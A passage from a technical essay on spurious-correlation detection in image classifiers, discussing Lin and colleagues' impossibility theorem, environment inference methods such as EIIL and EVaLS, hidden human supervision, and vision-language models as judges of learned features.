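|---|---|---|
| Shape is the stable cue | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Colour is the stable cue | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

The pooled data have the same distribution in both versions. Both cues match the label in 63.75 per cent of the images, only the colour does in 21.25 per cent, only the shape in 11.25 per cent, and neither in 3.75 per cent. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data therefore can't tell the versions apart. Someone who knew which environment each image came from could, because the stable cue matches the label equally often in every environment.

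Lin and colleagues trained classifiers on both versions and tested them in a new environment, where the unstable cue matched the label only 10 per cent of the time.

| Method | Environments known | Accuracy, shape stable | Accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

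*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL, 2020) starts from a trained network and searches for the two-way split of the data that most strongly violates invariance, meaning that the network's predictions relate to the labels differently in the two parts. It then trains a classifier to use features that work equally well in both parts. In both versions of this example, colour is the stronger cue, so a standard network relies on it and EIIL trains its classifier to avoid it. This helps when colour is spurious but ruins the classifier when colour is the intended cue.

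Lin and colleagues define invariant features as the direct causes of the label and treat all other features as spurious. Their general theorem shows that, for any distribution of inputs and labels that includes spurious features, another causal model produces the same distribution with different invariant features, including some that were spurious in the original model. Identifying the invariant features therefore requires assumptions or information beyond the inputs and labels.

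The penultimate layer doesn't remove this obstacle, because the network learned from the same inputs and labels. Its activations can show which features it uses, such as colour, and so rule out the ones it ignores. But the network uses colour in both versions of the digits, so the activations don't show whether it should use colour.

### What extra information is enough

Recording the environments removes the obstacle if they differ in the right way. Lin and colleagues show that other information $Z$ about each sample, such as the time or place of a photograph, can replace the environment labels. Let $\rho(Z)$ be a rule that uses this information to sort samples into environments, and let $H$ be the uncertainty that remains about the label $Y$. The method needs

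$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$$

for the invariant features $X_v$ and every such rule, and, for each spurious feature $X_s^k$, some rule with

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0.$$

The extra information must therefore add nothing about the label once the invariant features are known, and reveal some change in how each spurious feature relates to the label. In the version of the digits where shape is stable, splitting by environment leaves the uncertainty about the label given shape at 0.811 bits, but lowers the uncertainty given colour from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. This difference is enough in theory, but it is so small that detecting it could take many images.

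Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary for their method to find the invariant features. Together with some technical assumptions, the conditions are also sufficient. Splitting the data by the label itself can violate the requirement on invariant features, and so can choosing an environment separately for each sample, as EIIL does.

They also trained a classifier to recognise smiles in CelebA, with gender as the spurious attribute. Standard training reached 47.6 per cent accuracy in the worst test environment. Their method reached 67.3 per cent without gender labels when it had seven other annotations, including age, eyeglasses and blond hair. With only one of the seven, it did no better than standard training. Blond hair, an extra annotation in this task, is the class label in the hair-colour task on the same photographs.

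*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looks for the extra information in the input itself. The method uses features that are independent of the label but related to how the spurious features behave. For example, the light in a photograph may be unrelated to the type of bird, while waterbirds may appear on water more consistently in summer light. Splitting the images by light would then show that the link between background and bird type is unstable.

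Tan and colleagues prove that this works if suitable features exist for every spurious cue and the data satisfy an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out features that seem independent only because two causal effects cancel out. The coloured digits contain only shape and colour, so they have no other feature to split by, and the method therefore doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem.

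In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) study graphs, such as molecules. They require the relation between each spurious part and the label to change across environments, and the spurious part to be consistently stronger or consistently weaker than the invariant part. They write that this resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. But colour is the stronger cue in every environment of both versions of the digits, so both versions seem to meet the requirement, and someone would still have to know whether the stronger cue is the spurious one.

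Even environment labels are not always enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) finds that recovering the invariant features is statistically impossible when the environments are too similar. Its main criterion requires every spurious direction to show up in some difference between environments. Two environments provide only one difference, so they can't meet this criterion if the spurious features vary in several independent directions.

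### What the methods assume instead

Unsupervised detectors can succeed on benchmarks because they make assumptions about how spurious features behave. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions, since data alone can't justify them. The table lists the main ones and gives a case where each would mislead a detector.

| Assumption in place of a human judgement | Method that uses it | Case where it fails |
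|---|---|---|
| Errors expose the feature | NeuronTune | every held-out bird matches its background |
| Different classes share the feature | ShortcutProbe | cars and trucks both have wheels |
| Samples cluster by the feature | GEORGE, PRUSC | two styles of handwritten 7 form two clusters |
| The feature contributes most to confidence | EvA | plumage contributes more than a rare feeder |
| The feature varies most | whitening | plumage varies more than the background |
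| The feature lies off the object | comparison with object boxes | graffiti is painted on the freight car |

Assuming that spurious features lie off the object still requires someone to locate the object, even though it seems to require no judgement about individual features. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses boxes that people drew around the object in each of the about 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. These boxes are region annotations, so the method isn't strictly unsupervised. A box also can't help with a class such as "valley", where the surroundings are the object.

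How well a feature predicts the label doesn't reliably show whether it is spurious either. *FiLoRA* (2026) ranked groups of features by mutual information with the label. On MM-IMDb, a dataset for classifying films by genre, striking features of appearance and setting carried more information about the genre than several features that were mostly core. The genres were almost as easy to separate after removing all the core features as after removing all the spurious ones. A detector would have made many mistakes on this dataset whether it treated the most informative features as core or as spurious.

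### Supervision that remains without group labels

Lao (2026) argues in *Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning* that people also supervise a model when they choose its data and its training objective. Web photographs of tigers, for instance, tend to centre the animal in a typical pose, and photographs of cups often have the handle on the right. A network trained on such photographs without labels still learns from what photographers chose to show.

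The training objective can also encode a human judgement. Many methods teach a network to give similar representations to an image and its mirror image. This makes sense for most objects but not for road signs, where reversing an arrow changes its meaning.

Lao inspected the 287 papers with "unsupervised" in their titles at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, from 2020 to 2025. A growing share relied on networks pretrained by other researchers. Lao proposes that authors disclose six things, including the pretraining data, how it was filtered, and whether anyone tuned settings on the evaluation data.

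Lao discusses the objection that all learning involves human choices, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised methods is only semantic. Lao agrees that assumptions are unavoidable but replies that researchers need to know them to predict where a method will fail. This is a good reason to examine the detectors' less visible sources of supervision, even those that the strict definition of unsupervised detection allows.

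Class labels are the most direct source of human supervision. NeuronTune needs them to identify errors, and labelling a photo of a waterbird on land as "waterbird" reflects a human decision to classify the image by the bird rather than the background.

Pretraining is another source of human labels. Most of the image experiments start from a network trained on ImageNet, and Kirichenko and colleagues' results suggest that much of the later methods' success on Waterbirds comes from ImageNet's labels.

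The held-out set can also carry information about the spurious feature. The designers of Waterbirds could balance its validation set because they knew the background of every image. Suppose a network misclassifies 40 per cent of landbirds on water and 2 per cent of those on land. This is how the errors among 1,000 landbirds would divide:

| Held-out set | Errors on water | Errors on land | Share of errors on water |
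|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on water, as in training | 20 | 19 | 51% |
| 50% on water, as in validation | 200 | 10 | 95% |

A method that compares typical errors with typical correct answers would get a clear signal from the balanced set and a very weak one from the other. CelebA's validation set doesn't give detectors this advantage.

Finally, researchers often use group labels to choose settings. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* lists several methods, including AFR, that train without group labels but still need them for this step. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on samples where the network gave the true class a low probability. The choice of settings can matter as much as the method, as Sagawa and colleagues' experiment with early stopping showed.

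### EVaLS: choosing a model without group labels

The same paper introduces EVaLS, a method for retraining the last layer that also avoids group labels when choosing settings. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and their co-authors randomly split the validation set into two parts. From each class in one part, they take the $k$ images with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest, and retrain the last layer on them. Minority-group images are more common among those with high loss, so the selection is better balanced than the original data.

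They use the other part to choose $k$ and the remaining settings. EIIL splits each class into two environments, and they keep the classifier whose accuracy in its worst environment is highest. On datasets with spurious correlations, the minority group's share of a class differed between the two environments by 28.7 percentage points on average, so the inferred environments are rough substitutes for the true groups.

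The researchers also prove when selection by loss can balance the groups. They assume that the logits of the majority and minority of a class follow normal distributions with means $\mu_{\text{maj}}$ and $\mu_{\text{min}}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{maj}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{min}}$. If the minority varies more than the majority, a balanced selection always exists. If it varies less, its share $\varepsilon$ of the class must satisfy, among other conditions,

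$$\varepsilon \ge \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(-\frac{(\mu_{\text{maj}}-\mu_{\text{min}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{maj}}^2-\sigma_{\text{min}}^2)}-\log\frac{\sigma_{\text{maj}}}{\sigma_{\text{min}}}\right).$$

With standard deviations of 1.5 and 1 and means 3 apart, a minority of 1.8 per cent of the class is enough. If the means are only 1 apart, the minority must be 31 per cent. The method therefore works best when the network treats the two groups very differently, which requires it to rely strongly on the spurious feature.

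The table gives worst-group accuracy. UrbanCars has two spurious features, and deep feature reweighting had labels for only one of them.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
| EVaLS | none | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| EVaLS | choosing settings | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| AFR | choosing settings | 90.4% | 82.0% | 80.2% |
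| Deep feature reweighting | retraining and choosing settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 79.6% |

Choosing EVaLS's settings without group labels changed its accuracy by less than 1.5 points on each dataset. This is good evidence that inferred environments can replace group labels for choosing settings on these datasets. CelebA is the most convincing case, since Waterbirds' validation set is already balanced. UrbanCars also shows a possible advantage over group labels, because labels for one spurious feature don't protect against another, unlabelled one.

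The researchers treat MultiNLI and CivilComments as outside the scope of EVaLS because, in the classes they report, the inferred environments had almost the same mix of groups, with differences of 0.8 to 1.9 points. EVaLS also gets its environments from EIIL, which assumes that a strong cue in the trained network is spurious. The digits with colour as the stable cue violate this assumption, so EVaLS might choose the wrong settings there too.

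Ghaznavi and colleagues say their results are consistent with the impossibility theorem because EVaLS doesn't try to identify spurious attributes. It makes a trained model less dependent on whatever shortcuts the model has learned, but doesn't produce a neuron, region or description that someone could check.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, could replace the person who looks at the images that most activate a neuron. It would have to name the feature and then decide whether the feature belongs to the class. Researchers have tested how well these models name features much more than how well they make that decision.

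Automatically assigned neuron names can be wrong. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) used CLIP to name each neuron after the best-matching concept in a list. This procedure returns a name even if the neuron doesn't correspond to any human concept, and the study found that some of the names were misleading.

Naming a neuron also doesn't show that it matters. In a network that classifies land use in satellite images, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) labelled 41.65 per cent of the neurons in one layer "fishing". Removing all of them didn't change the accuracy for any class. Neurons labelled "pink" or "purple" were less common but had much more effect.

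Candidate features can also come from image captions instead of neurons. *SPELUNKA* (2026) generates a caption for each image, extracts objects, descriptions and settings from the captions, and merges equivalent terms such as "tv" and "television". It then tests which of these terms a vision-language model associates with a class. Nobody has to guess the features in advance, but the method misses any feature that the captions leave out, which may include a small hospital tag or a slight colour cast.

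Recent comparisons with human judgements are encouraging for simple questions about what an image or text contains.

| Study | What the model judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *DifFRACT* | content of generated images | agreed with individual annotators about as often as they agreed with each other in four of five experiments |
| *Less is Enough* | relevance of text features to a task | annotators confirmed 84 to 86% of the features it selected |
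| *SpurLens* | presence of a proposed cue in a photograph | high agreement with people |

*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generators, also shows that agreement between a model and human annotators varies widely with the question. On tasks with one annotator, agreement ranged from 63 per cent for judging reflections to 99.7 per cent. The model judged that a reflection had disappeared from 16 of 85 images, while the annotator said so for 44. When the model replaced the annotators, one measured effect shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points and was no longer significant.

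The comparison in *Less is Enough* (2026) covers only features that GPT-4o-mini had selected as relevant, so it doesn't show how many relevant features the model missed. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the selected features for each task. To validate *SpurLens*, people checked whether an object detector had correctly found a cue such as lily pads, not whether lily pads are part of the class "American alligator".

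None of these comparisons tests whether a model and a person agree that a feature is core or spurious. *LINE* (2026) comes closer because it tests its neuron names on features from Salient ImageNet. But Singla and Feizi's online workers labeled those features "core" or "spurious", and the language model supplies only the names.

Other methods explicitly rely on human input. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025), a person specifies what matters for each class, and a vision-language model compares the classifier's explanations for individual images with that specification. To save computation, the method checks only the training images on which the classifier is most confident, assuming that shortcuts make it confident. The classifier may be confident on some of those images because they show the object very clearly.

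*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores neurons in the last feature layer against a list of valid concepts for each class. For honeycombs, the list includes "hexagonal cells" and "dripping honey". An empty honeycomb has no honey, so one could reasonably call honey a spurious feature. But because honey is on the list, the method treats a neuron that responds to it as valid, no matter how accurately the method matches neurons to concepts.

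A vision-language model that makes this decision without a list would rely on what people have written about honeycombs and what they have photographed alongside them. In Lin and colleagues' terms, this is extra information from outside the dataset. It could resolve many ordinary cases, but it is still human judgement, and the model may repeat common associations between an object and its surroundings. Someone also has to state the task in the prompt, because the answer to "Is water part of the class?" depends on whether the task is to classify bird type or habitat.

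*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) argues for automatic judgements because human labels are expensive and subjective, and may flag features that appear with a class only by chance. In its experiments, removing the spurious attributes found by its automatic method gave similar or better accuracy on new kinds of data than removing those found by people. This is evidence that the automatic choices are useful for correcting a model. It is weaker evidence that they correctly identify what defines a class, since removing a core feature can also raise accuracy on a particular test set.

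### A short list for a person to review

The best case for unsupervised methods is that they can rank the features a model relies on, leaving a person to judge whether the top few are spurious. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because the person supplies the missing information. In the example with two teams, the detector only has to identify that the network responds to water, and each team can decide whether that is a problem.

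Reviewing only a short list can greatly reduce the time needed. ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons give about two million class-neuron pairs. Neuhaus and colleagues' labeller took roughly 4.5 seconds per pair. At that pace, judging every pair would take about 2,560 hours, compared with about 13 hours for the first review of their short list.

*Clarify* (2024) gives further evidence that a little human input is useful. Researchers used an interface for describing a model's mistakes in words and identified 31 misconceptions in ImageNet models that they believe nobody had reported before. In each affected class, a standard model did worse on the images without the spurious feature. The researchers had built the interface themselves, so other people might find fewer problems.

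A short list can omit the most harmful feature, and a reviewer who sees only that list can't notice the omission. This is a risk when a vision-language model filters the candidates first. If the filter removes a spurious feature, the trained network may continue to rely on it, while a core feature left on the list takes the reviewer only a few seconds to reject. It is therefore safer to keep every candidate, rank them using the vision-language model's outputs, and have the reviewer check a random sample from the bottom of the list.
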